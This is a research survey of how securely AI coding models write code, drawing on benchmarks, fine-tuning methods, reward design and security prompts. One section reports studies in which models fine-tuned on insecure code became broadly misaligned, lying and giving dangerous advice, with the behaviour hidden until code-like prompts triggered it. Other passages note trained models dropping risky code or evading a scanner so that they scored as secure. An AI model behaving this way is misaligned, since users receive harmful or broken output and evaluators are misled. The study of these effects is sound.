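In cross-site scripting (CWE-79), a program puts a user's text into a web page without making it harmless, so the text can run as code in another visitor's browser. OpenAI's flagship models went from failing this test often to never failing it. Google's, DeepSeek's and MiniMax's models also improved substantially, but Z.ai's improved only slightly, Moonshot's got worse, and all or nearly all working programs from Qwen's models remained vulnerable. On path traversal, the OpenAI and DeepSeek flagships improved strongly, while at least half of the working programs from the newest models in every other family were insecure.

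A different set of families did well on XPath injection (CWE-643), where an attacker alters a query that searches an XML document. OpenAI's models stopped making the error and Moonshot's and Z.ai's nearly did, but most of the working programs from DeepSeek's models still had it. DeepSeek's models were among the best on two common web flaws but among the worst on this similar one. General capability can't easily explain that difference, which suggests that each developer's training data matters.

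### Weaknesses that return in newer models

The clearest case of a newer model introducing a flaw is in a text search function. Code from the earlier flagship models of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek looked for the user's search term as plain text. Code from the newest ones treats the term as a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text. This makes the function more flexible but lets an attacker supply a pattern that takes an enormous time to check.

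The pattern `(a+)+b`, for example, matches one or more groups of the letter a followed by a b. Given 30 a's and no b, a simple matching program may try all $2^{29}$ (more than 500 million) ways of dividing the a's into groups before it reports no match. An attacker can send such a string to keep a server busy. This weakness is known as uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400).

The new flaw here comes from more ambitious code, not from a failure to correct an old mistake. It may still have a human source, since programmers also build regular expressions from user input. A model that attempts more of what experienced programmers do can also repeat more of their mistakes.

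Out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125), in which a program reads memory past the end of a list or piece of text, also returned in newer models. Cannavale and colleagues found none in the working programs written by GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. They found them in 90% of GPT-4.1's working programs and in all of those written by GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Santos de Moura and colleagues likewise found them in OpenAI's newest models but not in GPT-4o.

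Cannavale and colleagues attribute the increase to newer models writing more complex code, which calculates memory addresses directly to gain speed. The explanation is plausible, but they give no example and do not measure complexity. In the later study, the rate also rose in the middle versions of some open-weight families but then fell below its starting point, so more capable models do not always make this mistake more often.

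Integer overflow (CWE-190) occurs when a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never made this error, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate among the newest models. Eval injection (CWE-95), in which a program runs a user's text as code, also reappeared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Santos de Moura and colleagues do not identify a cause for either change.

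These results for single weaknesses are less reliable than the overall gaps. The 119 tasks cover 31 types of weakness, and some types have only one or two tasks, so a model that solves a task the same way every time can score 0% or 100%. In Cannavale and colleagues' results, all of GPT-4o's working programs for the integer overflow category were vulnerable, while all of those from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 were secure. For every model Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, the 11 C tasks on memory errors had the lowest overall vulnerability rate of any language group, so the return of out-of-bounds reads does not mean newer models handle memory badly in general.

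### What the prompt and the programming language contribute

Some of the insecure code came from the prompt. One task asks for a function that unpacks an archive. An attacker can give a file in the archive a name such as `../../settings`, so that it lands outside the intended folder and may overwrite an important file. The C and C++ prompts include example code that does not check for such names, and the models reproduced it. The Go prompt has no such example, and most of the Go programs included a check.

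This is context imitation, although the comparison doesn't prove that the example caused the flaw, because the programming language differed too. Python also has a ready-made function for unpacking archives, and the models called it without the option that blocks such files.

The results were similar for YAML, a format for storing settings and other data. The Python prompt imports a loader that can run commands hidden in a file, and the models mostly used it. About one program in five called a safe loading function instead, and all of those were secure. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, no working program had the flaw (CWE-502). The newest DeepSeek models failed almost every time in this category, while older ones had done better. Perhaps the newest models follow the supplied imports more closely, but the study does not test this.

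Libraries influenced the results on the task of checking a signed token, such as one that proves a visitor has logged in. The program should accept only the signing method it expects. Across all 32 models, 73% of working programs in Go and 71% in C failed this test (CWE-347), but only 4% in Python. The insecure programs in Go, C and JavaScript verified the signature with the key but accepted any signing method from the same group. Python's library requires the programmer to name a method before it will read a token, so nearly every Python program named one.

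Programmers who use this Python library have to write the safe version, so copying their code produces safe code. In Go and C, programmers don't have to name the method, so copied code may leave it out. The result is consistent with models inheriting human habits, but a model that had only learned the library's rules would write the same Python.

Other differences seem to reflect how much effort a safe version takes. A Python or Go program can prevent cross-site scripting with one call to an existing function, while a C program has to include its own function. Gemini 3.7 Flash's Python and Go programs almost never had this vulnerability, but all its working C programs did. Models also mostly used Python's built-in way to analyse a mathematical expression without running it, but in JavaScript, which has no equivalent, they mostly ran the user's text as code.

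C had the highest vulnerability rate of the five main language groups in 27 of the 32 models. Cannavale and colleagues had found that the gap changed similarly in all five languages and concluded that language was not a major factor. The findings are compatible because large differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over all weaknesses.

CWEval cannot show whether a model learned an insecure line from its training data, because its tasks are new functions with no human original to compare against. The agent benchmark by Wu and colleagues offers some direct evidence. Their security experts examined 20 failures from each of six agents and found that Claude Fable 5 most often reproduced the original project's code word for word, including the vulnerability. GPT-5.6 Sol also often rewrote the original from memory. These two agents had the highest secure scores of the six,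 so a model can copy human flaws more faithfully than other models and still write secure code more often. Because the experts examined only failures, their findings do not show how common such copying is overall.

### Results for models released since

No one appears to have published CWEval results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, both released after the models in these studies. The two models improved on their predecessors in Endor Labs' agent benchmark, and Compagna calls GPT-6 Astra's gain the largest he has recorded from one generation to the next for OpenAI's Codex agent.

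Smaller changes on that benchmark deserve less confidence. An earlier post by Endor Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol a secure score of 23.5%, slightly above GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and described steady improvement. The later post lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.1%, which would make it the least secure of the three. This 3.4-point difference between the model's two scores is larger than any difference between the three models in the earlier post.

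Veracode reports less progress across the market. In its *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), models passed its security tests 56% of the time on average, and the company says the failure rate has not changed since its first report. More than half the models scored between 50% and 53%, but GPT-5.5 reached 68%, so a flat average can hide gains by the leading models. Specialising in code did not appear to improve security, as coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%. Veracode sells security testing, so it benefits if customers believe that AI-written code remains unsafe.

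## Fine-tuning on insecure and on secure code

Fine-tuning experiments train one model a little further on chosen code and measure how its output changes. Size and pretraining stay the same, so the difference comes from the extra training, whereas comparisons between model releases mix several causes. Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples of vulnerable and repaired code has raised the share of secure code that models write from about 60% to about 90%, on the types of weakness the examples covered. Much of that gain disappears when the programs are also required to work.

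### Rewarding the fix and penalising the flaw

He and Vechev (2023) introduced an early method, SVEN, in *Large Language Models for Code*. They collected 803 pairs of functions from GitHub commits, each with a vulnerable version and its fix, covering nine types of weakness. In one pair, the fix for a cross-site scripting flaw passes the user's text through `markupsafe.escape` and changes nothing else.

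Since only the changed tokens make the difference between the two versions, SVEN treats them separately. It leaves the model's parameters as they are and trains two "prefixes", short sequences of numbers that the model processes as if they came before the prompt. One prefix steers the model towards secure code and the other towards vulnerable code. Each is about 0.1% of the model's size. For a training program with label $c$ (secure or vulnerable), the quantity to minimise is

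$$-\sum_t m_t\log P_c(x_t)\;-\;w_1\sum_t m_t\log\frac{P_c(x_t)}{P_c(x_t)+P_{\bar c}(x_t)}\;+\;w_2\sum_t(1-m_t)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_c\,\|\,P)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 for changed tokens and 0 for the others. $P_c$ is the model's next-token probability with the matching prefix, $P_{\bar c}$ with the opposite prefix, and $P$ with no prefix. The $\log P_c$ term makes the changed tokens more likely under the matching prefix. The fraction makes them less likely under the opposite prefix, so the vulnerable line also becomes less likely under the secure prefix. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and the KL term keeps the model's predictions for unchanged code close to the original ones. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the balance between security and general ability.

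He and Vechev tested CodeGen on 18 tasks adapted from the first Copilot study. Of the programs that compiled or parsed, the 2.7-billion-parameter model's were secure 59.1% of the time without a prefix, 92.3% with the secure prefix and 36.8% with the vulnerable one. A program counted as secure if the CodeQL scanner did not find the weakness its task was designed to invite. CodeGen models with 350 million and 6.1 billion parameters also started near 60% and rose above 85%, so size made little difference before or after the training.

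SafeCoder, which He, Vero and colleagues (2024) describe in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, applies the same idea while a model learns to follow instructions. It changes the model's own parameters and mixes the security examples with ordinary ones. For the changed tokens of a vulnerable program, the penalty is

$$-\sum_t m_t\log\bigl(1-P(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})\bigr)$$

An insecure token adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 if the probability was 0.1. To find more examples, the researchers searched 145 million commits by keyword and used CodeQL to confirm that the vulnerability was gone. They found 465 examples this way, and SVEN's data brought the total to 1,268, covering 25 types of weakness in six languages.

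The table shows the results for SafeCoder and SVEN. SafeCoder's "before" scores are for a model given the same instruction tuning without the security examples. SafeCoder's security scores come from 60 tasks and SVEN's from 18.

| Method and model | Secure before | Secure after | HumanEval pass@1 before | HumanEval pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, CodeGen 2.7B | 59.1% | 92.3% | 14.0% | 11.7% |
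| SafeCoder, StarCoder 1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| SafeCoder, StarCoder 3B | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| SafeCoder, CodeLlama 7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| SafeCoder, Phi-2 2.7B | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| SafeCoder, Llama 2 7B | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| SafeCoder, Mistral 7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

With SafeCoder, all the models ended with a secure share near 90%, although the best solved more than three times as many HumanEval problems as the weakest. Penalizing vulnerable tokens during training helped, as did training on secure code. Without the penalty, the secure share fell from 92.1% to 87.0% for StarCoder 1B and from 90.9% to 79.0% for Phi-2.

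### Secure programs that no longer work

The HumanEval scores barely changed, but HumanEval does not include the security tasks. A model could keep its general ability and still write useless code wherever it detects a security risk.

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) tested the same programs for both security and correctness. On one task about cross-site scripting, SVEN raised the share of secure programs from 22.8% to 100%, but the share that were both secure and correct fell from 18% to 4%. That combined share fell on 11 of the 33 tasks that covered SVEN's nine types of weakness, even though the security score did not fall on any of those 11.

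Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, ran a larger check on 1,140 Python tasks with unit tests, using three scanners. SVEN and SafeCoder each lowered the share of programs that both worked and drew no security warning. Among tasks where the original model had written working, secure code, the SafeCoder version's program did not work for 21% with Qwen2.5-Coder and 84% with Mistral. These figures exaggerate the loss because they cover only tasks the original model had solved, and any second attempt would fail some of those. But the overall scores fell too.

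The researchers then read 69 programs that SVEN had made secure but broken. In three quarters of them, the model had left out the vulnerable code. A few contained nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over.

They also checked a sample of 44 programs by hand and found that 21 were vulnerable. CodeQL had flagged only 2 of those. He et al. used CodeQL both to choose SafeCoder's new training examples and to score its output, so their models may partly have learned to avoid what CodeQL detects.

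*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) retested SafeCoder on two benchmarks and found opposite results. On CyberSecEval, which searches the code for insecure patterns, SafeCoder raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's programs judged secure from 61.5% to 67.9%. On CWEval, which attacks the program as it runs, SafeCoder lowered that share from 33.6% to 19.5%. A program that leaves out the risky part contains no insecure pattern, but it would probably fail a test that runs it.

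The stronger models also lost more of their general ability with SafeCoder. On HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's score fell from 79.9% to 62.1%, while the much weaker CodeLlama 7B's score rose from 26.0% to 34.9%. The general examples that SafeCoder mixes in may have been better than CodeLlama's earlier training data but worse than Qwen's.

These retests may be unfair to SafeCoder. Wu and colleagues applied it to models already trained to follow instructions, a use that He and colleagues say SafeCoder does not address, and compared it with a method of their own. Even so, three separate checks found that security scores alone overstate what the training achieves.

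### Fine-tuning commercial models

The SVEN and SafeCoder papers tested only open models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The training examples were secure completions of ten unfinished programs in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go, each built around one type of weakness. The researchers wrote the completions by hand and checked them with CodeQL.

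Before fine-tuning, most of the programs had at least one weakness. The share ranged from 43% for o4-mini in Go to 90% for GPT-4.1 in JavaScript. Fine-tuning reduced the number of flawed programs by 63% to 68%, depending on the model. Total severity, the sum of a 0-to-10 score for every weakness found, fell further, by 76% to 83%, because the remaining weaknesses were milder. In the study's summary, the reduction is given as about 80% compared with the best prompting method, but in its tables the baseline is each model's unmodified output.

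Fine-tuning eliminated SQL injection and unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds data from an untrusted source and may run code hidden in it. It worked less well on missing input checks, which fell by only 33% in o4-mini's code. These checks depend on what each program should accept, so a model cannot learn one standard line that works for every program.

Fine-tuning also added new weaknesses in 7.5% to 15% of task-language combinations. For example, under every method in the study, models sometimes checked user input with regular expressions that an attacker could make extremely slow. Some newer flagship models made the same mistake on CWEval.

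The study's main problem is that it trained the models on solutions to the same ten programs it later used to test them. The models may have learned those solutions and might show no improvement on other programs. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues also describe no functional tests, so the fine-tuned models may have left out risky code, as SVEN did.

### Did the models already know how to write secure code?

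A gain of 30 points from about a thousand examples has two possible explanations. The model may have already learned the secure patterns in pretraining and needed only a little fine-tuning to use them. Chen and colleagues would then say it was already capable of writing secure code, because their definition of capability includes what a little fine-tuning brings out. Alternatively, the examples may have taught the model how to handle the weaknesses that the test covers.

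Several facts about SVEN favour the first explanation. The original CodeGen already wrote secure code in most attempts, so it could produce the safe patterns without SVEN. SVEN added very few parameters, and the same training data could make the model's code either more or less secure. But putting the comment "The following code is secure" before the code had no effect, so if CodeGen had a general idea of secure code, describing it in words did not make the model use it.

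Testing for weaknesses that the training left out can help distinguish the two explanations. If training brings out a general habit of writing secure code, those weaknesses should become rarer too.

| Method and model | Weaknesses tested | Secure before | Secure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, CodeGen 2.7B | 4 untrained types | 53.4% | 77.1% |
| SVEN, CodeGen 2.7B | 13 other untrained types | 49.1% | 57.3% |
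| SafeCoder, StarCoder 1B | untrained types | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| SafeCoder, CodeLlama 7B | untrained types | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| SafeCoder, Phi-2 2.7B | untrained types | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| SafeCoder, Mistral 7B | untrained types | 57.7% | 67.4% |

SVEN gained 33 points on its trained types, 24 on the first set of untrained types and 8 on the second. One of the four types in the first set, memory access outside permitted bounds (CWE-119), is the parent category of two trained types, so part of the 24-point gain is probably not real generalisation. But SVEN also helped with hardcoded passwords, which have little to do with anything in its training data. SafeCoder gained almost nothing except in Mistral, although it covered more types of weakness.

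This points to many separate habits more than to one general ability. Training CodeGen to check for null pointers does not reliably make it sanitize user input, or vice versa. SafeCoder's data support this. When He and colleagues trained StarCoder 1B on SVEN's examples alone, the share of secure code across all 60 tasks was 74.1% instead of 92.1%, and the model did poorly on vulnerability types that those examples did not cover.

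However, a model that fails on an untrained type may know the safe version and not use it. A better test would sample the original model hundreds of times on every task. If it occasionally wrote secure, working programs for a task, the training could have just made them more common, but if it never did, the training must have taught it something new.

### Removing flawed code from the training data

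Developers could also remove flawed code before training. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by fine-tuning two copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-Coder. One copy trained on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, and the other on the same set without the 5% that the scanner Semgrep had flagged and another 1% with syntax errors. Both copies then wrote functions from the same 551,641 descriptions.

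| | Before fine-tuning | All the data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flagged problem | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with a syntax error | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Total problems | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security problems (calculated) | about 5,100 | about 5,000 | about 2,800 |
| HumanEval pass@1 | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Removing about 6% of the functions cut the share of flagged output by almost two thirds, with no clear loss of functional correctness. In one case, the copy trained on all the functions used MD5, an outdated way to compute a fingerprint of data, while the copy trained on clean code used the stronger SHA-256.

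This is the cleanest evidence so far that flawed training code causes flawed output, since the two copies differed only in their fine-tuning data. But most of the problems concerned style or maintenance. Security problems fell by about 45%, compared with 69% for all problems. Semgrep did both the cleaning and the scoring, so the experiment cannot show whether flaws it misses became rarer.

The two most notable problems in the output were method calls missing their parentheses and `if` statements whose two branches did the same thing. Improta and colleagues say that both are rare in human code, so copying does not explain all the flawed output. The model fine-tuned on clean data still wrote flagged code 2.16% of the time, which must have come from its pretraining or from its own mistakes.

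Results from He and Vechev also suggest that careful selection of training data matters more than quantity. They trained a version of SVEN on about 19 times as many pairs, taking every change from the commits without checking whether it fixed a vulnerability. This version did worse on both security and functional correctness.

### Rewarding programs that pass tests

Filtering the training data changes which code a model imitates, while reinforcement learning on unit tests rewards programs that pass, even if they were unlikely given the training data.

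In one common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes several programs for the same task. Each program $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and training makes the program more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Suppose that the task is to write a message to a log, and that six of eight programs pass the unit tests. Five of the six allow log injection, and one prevents it by removing line breaks first. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, all six have an advantage of 0.58 and the two failures have −1.73. The secure program gets exactly the same encouragement as the five insecure ones.

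Training on unit tests alone could even make a model's code less secure. If the extra security step sometimes goes wrong, secure attempts will fail the tests more often than insecure ones, and training will favour the insecure version. Measuring this would require comparing one model's conditional vulnerability rate before and after such training.

One remedy is to add a security check to the reward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) weights functional tests at 0.6 and the security scanner Bandit at 0.4. In its pilot experiment, however, Bandit flagged no programs from any model. Every program therefore got the same security score, which cancels out when training subtracts the average reward, so the pilot shows no gain in security. A security reward can only improve a model on tasks where the model sometimes writes insecure code.

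Wu and colleagues dealt with this by generating 24,000 requests, each likely to lead to one of 24 types of weakness. Their method, SecCoderX, also replaces the scanner with an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained to detect vulnerabilities. The model's input includes the type of weakness each request is likely to lead to. On four test sets, it found 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, but about 41% of its warnings were false alarms.

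Writing unit tests for 24,000 requests would have been expensive, so the researchers rewarded similarity to the program that the model wrote before training. The total reward is

$$r=r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{secure}}+r_{\text{length}}+r_{\text{secure}}\,r_{\text{length}}\,(1+r_{\text{structure}})$$

The security part is 2 if the judge finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length part is 1 if the program is no more than 30% shorter or 50% longer than the old one, and falls to −2 for larger changes. The structure part measures how closely the two programs' structures match, from 0 to 1. A correctly formatted secure program of similar length with a structure score of 0.8 earns 7.6, while a vulnerable one earns 2. An empty program has no vulnerabilities but earns −3, so the model cannot gain by deleting the risky code.

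The table shows the results on CWEval. In the combined score, a secure program earns credit in proportion to the number of unit tests it passes, and an insecure program earns none.

| Model | Version | Secure | Unit tests passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | Original | 23.5% | 42.5% | 19.0% |
| | SafeCoder | 21.0% | 35.9% | 15.6% |
| | SecCoderX | 24.4% | 44.9% | 18.1% |
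| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Original | 32.8% | 59.1% | 30.4% |
| | SafeCoder | 18.6% | 39.7% | 16.4% |
| | SecCoderX | 42.0% | 56.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Original | 33.6% | 60.2% | 32.9% |
| | SafeCoder | 19.5% | 41.3% | 16.0% |
| | SecCoderX | 38.7% | 56.1% | 34.3% |

SecCoderX avoided SafeCoder's large losses, but its gains were small. Wu and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 10% in the combined score, averaged over CWEval and CyberSecEval, which equals 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points. On CWEval alone, the combined score fell by 0.9 points for CodeLlama and rose by 3.9 and 1.4 points for the two Qwen models. CWEval has about 119 tasks, so the smaller changes amount to one or two tasks. On CyberSecEval, another language model judged whether the programs worked, which is weaker evidence than running them.

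For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, nearly all the improvement in security came from rewarding it directly. The average share of secure code was 47.6% before training, 54.0% after training with the full method, and 48.1% after training without the security part of the reward.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models already had the knowledge to write secure code and needed only a suitable reward to bring it out. Reinforcement learning supports this conclusion better than SafeCoder's results do, because it never shows the model a secure program and can only increase how often the model writes code it already produces sometimes. The same limit may explain the small gains, because there is nothing to reward if the model never writes the safe version.

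### Training on insecure code

SVEN's vulnerable prefix had already shown that a little training can make a model's code much less secure. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that such training can also change how a model behaves outside programming. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers ordinary coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice when asked about unrelated subjects. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that results from training on a narrow task.

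Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested in *Conditional misalignment* whether adding harmless examples to the training data prevents misalignment. They fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them eight general questions, such as what they would wish for. They repeated the questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts slightly resemble the insecure examples. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

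| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Ordinary questions | Answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The harmless examples hid the misalignment without removing it. Some still appeared with the Python format when only 5% of the mix was insecure code. GPT-4.1, the newer model and better programmer, was affected more than GPT-4o, but two models are too few to show a trend with capability. The questions tested general behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often the models wrote insecure code.

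The result resembles context imitation, since a feature of the prompt brings back behaviour the model learned in similar contexts. It also suggests that later training on good examples may not fully correct a model. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, the models could pass the ordinary questions and still give misaligned answers to prompts that looked like code.

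Human bugs in ordinary training data may not have this effect. Most are accidents surrounded by correct code, whereas the assistant in these examples gave insecure code to every user who asked for help. The apparent purpose of the code seems to matter. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for teaching, Betley and colleagues found no spread to other subjects. Dubiński and colleagues later found some spread in GPT-4.1, but only when the test prompts also mentioned an educational purpose.

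## Security instructions, reasoning and self-review

Unlike fine-tuning, a prompt does not change a model's parameters, so any improvement from a prompt must come from abilities the model already had. Researchers have tried to get models to use these abilities by asking for secure code in general terms, naming the weakness to avoid, letting the model reason before it answers, and having it review and repair its own programs. Most of these methods reduce the number of flaws, but some also produce more programs that do not work.

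### What a security reminder costs

*BaxBench* (2025) measured both effects. Each of its 392 tasks is to write the server side of a small web application in one of 14 programming frameworks. Functional tests check whether the application works, and prepared attacks then probe it for vulnerabilities. An application counts as secure only if it passes all the functional tests and every attack fails.

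One application, Calculator, receives an arithmetic expression as text and returns the result. The easiest solution is to run the text as code, for example with `eval(expression)` in Python. Given `2+3*4`, the program returns 14 and passes its tests, but an attacker can send a command instead of arithmetic and the server will run it. A safe program has to check the text first or calculate the result without running it. Secure Calculator programs were 15.1% longer than insecure ones, compared with 5% across all tasks. The check can also break the program, for instance by allowing only digits and the four basic operators, which would reject `(2+3)*4`.

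The researchers compared three prompts. One did not mention security, one asked the model to follow security best practices, and one gave instructions for avoiding each weakness they expected in the application. They call the last prompt unrealistic because a developer would have to predict every flaw. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 351 tasks, alone and in the agent framework OpenHands. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

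| Setting | Reminder | Functional | Functional and secure | Gap in points | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | None | 53.6% | 32.9% | 20.7 | 39% |
| Model alone | General | 45.5% | 34.5% | 11.0 | 24% |
| Model alone | Specific | 41.0% | 35.4% | 5.6 | 14% |
| Agent | None | 59.5% | 31.8% | 27.7 | 47% |
| Agent | General | 47.7% | 35.1% | 12.6 | 26% |
| Agent | Specific | 45.9% | 39.0% | 6.9 | 15% |

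If $f$ is the functional score and $v$ the conditional vulnerability rate, the share of programs that are both working and secure is $f(1-v)$. A reminder that changes these values to $f'$ and $v'$ raises that share only if

$$\frac{f'}{f}>\frac{1-v}{1-v'}$$

With the specific reminder, the model's functional score fell by 12.6 points, from 53.6% to 41.0%. The secure share still rose by 2.5 points, because it would have dropped only if the functional score had fallen below about 38%. The model produced about five extra broken programs for each extra secure one, and the agent produced about two.

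Reminders are still useful to someone who accepts any program that works, because a broken program is easier to notice than a vulnerable one. With a reminder, this person would get vulnerable code on 5.6% of tasks instead of 20.7%. But the reminder does not turn most of the vulnerable programs into secure ones.

### Checklists and instructions the model writes itself

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues tested three security prompts on the ten unfinished programs from their fine-tuning experiment, and added GPT-5 to the models. One prompt showed the model insecure code and told it not to write anything similar. Another gave it a checklist, with items such as validating input and preventing cross-site scripting. The third had the model write its own instructions for secure coding and then follow them. They call the checklist prompt "chain-of-thought", but the checklist lists precautions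 and does not test the effect of reasoning.

The table shows how much each prompt reduced the number of programs with at least one weakness, averaged over four programming languages. The last column is calculated from the study's figures for each language.

| Model | Insecure example | Checklist | Model's own instructions | Flawed programs before and after own instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
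| GPT-4.1 | 22.5% | 42.8% | 54.0% | 77% → 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.8% | 27.5% | 46.3% | 74% → 40% |
| o4-mini | 11.0% | 37.3% | 41.5% | 64% → 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 4.0% | 30.8% | 39.8% | 69% → 44% |
| GPT-5 | 11.5% | 41.5% | 50.0% | 66% → 34% |

The insecure example helped least, and in JavaScript it increased the number of flawed programs by 11% to 26% for three of the five models. This may be context imitation, with the models copying the example despite the warning.

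The prompts also introduced new types of weakness in 12.5% to 32.5% of task-language combinations, compared with 7.5% to 15% for fine-tuning. However, some of the remaining warnings are less serious than they look. The checklist removed fewer than half of the hardcoded passwords, but many of these passwords were placeholders such as `yourpassword`, which the model wrote because it had no real one.

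Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues did not test whether the programs worked, so their results may hide a loss of working programs like the one *BaxBench* found. They also relied mainly on a scanner to find vulnerabilities. *BaxBench* ran a different scanner, Snyk Code, on 237 working programs by OpenAI's o1, and it missed 64 of the programs that the paper's attacks had exploited, about half of them. A prompt can therefore reduce the number of scanner warnings without making the code safer to the same degree.

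### Do stronger models gain more from a reminder?

In *BaxBench*, the general security reminder clearly helped three reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but made no significant difference to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answer without reasoning first. The reasoning models also lost less functionality. Capability alone does not explain these differences, because DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 56% on functionality without a reminder.

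In the scanner results, however, GPT-4.1, which does not reason, improved most with all three prompts, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 improved less. GPT-4.1 started with the most flawed code, so it had more room to improve. GPT-5 ended with the smallest share of flawed programs.

A general security reminder does not solve the problem for the newest agents either. Endor Labs includes one in its benchmark, and more than half of Claude Fable 5.1's working solutions were still vulnerable. But the benchmark has no runs without the reminder, so it does not show how much the reminder helped. CWEval has prompts with and without a request for secure code, which would allow such a comparison, but Santos de Moura and colleagues used only the prompts without one. It is therefore unclear whether a reminder helps the strongest current models more than weaker ones.

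### Separating reasoning from newer training

Reasoning models are usually newer than the models they are compared with, and developers have trained them differently. This makes the effect of reasoning hard to isolate, as the *BaxBench* scores without a reminder show.

| Model | Reasons before answering | Functional | Functional and secure | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | 62% | 31% | 50% |
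| o3-mini | Yes | 61% | 37% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 56% | 35% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 56% | 34% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | No | 45% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 40% | 19% | 53% |

The two DeepSeek models are the best pair to compare because they share a pretrained model. Working code from R1, the reasoning model, was vulnerable less often (38% against 53%). However, R1 also had different post-training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Among the other models, o1's working code was vulnerable about as often as GPT-4o's, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not use reasoning, did as well as o3-mini.

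The agent experiment avoids this problem by giving the same model more steps. Without a reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote more working programs as an agent than alone, but slightly fewer secure ones. With the specific reminder, the share of secure programs was 3.6 percentage points higher for the agent than for the model alone. Extra computation seems to have improved security only when the prompt included the specific reminder.

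Models can improve between releases without reasoning, as the GPT results had already shown. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran every DeepSeek version without reasoning, and the gap between functionality and security still narrowed. Google's models switched from answering directly to reasoning, but their gap did not change significantly at one attempt per task.

GPT-5 reasoning models stood out in Veracode's 2025 tests, and the smaller GPT-5 Mini did better than the main GPT-5 model, with 72% of its programs passing the security tests (Watson, 2025, *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate*). The newer GPT-5.5 scored 68% in Veracode's 2026 report. If the two tests are comparable, a newer reasoning model does not always write more secure code. None of these studies ran one model on the same tasks with its reasoning switched on and off, which would be the clearest test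 of whether reasoning helps.

### Can models recognise vulnerable code?

*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 20 models write secure code and recognise flaws. Its test, CoV-Eval, has 324 unfinished programs. Of these, 54 come from the first Copilot study, and the other 270 are more complex and were created with help from GPT-4o. The test also has 531 finished programs, and a model must say whether each one has a vulnerability and choose its type from a list of 18.

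In the study, most models identified vulnerable code well but still wrote it. Sixteen of the 20 models scored above 80% on F1, a measure that combines the share of flawed programs a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. When completing the unfinished programs, the models wrote vulnerable code 21% to 44% of the time.

The detection scores are much less impressive than they look, because 477 of the 531 programs were flawed and only 54 were clean. A model that calls every program vulnerable gets

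$$F_1=\frac{2\times477}{2\times477+54+0}=94.64\%$$

where 54 is the number of false alarms and 0 the number of missed flaws. Two models, Qwen1.5-14B and ChatGLM3-6B, got exactly this score, and no model did better. The number of clean programs that the other models flagged can be calculated from their F1 scores and the share of flawed programs they found.

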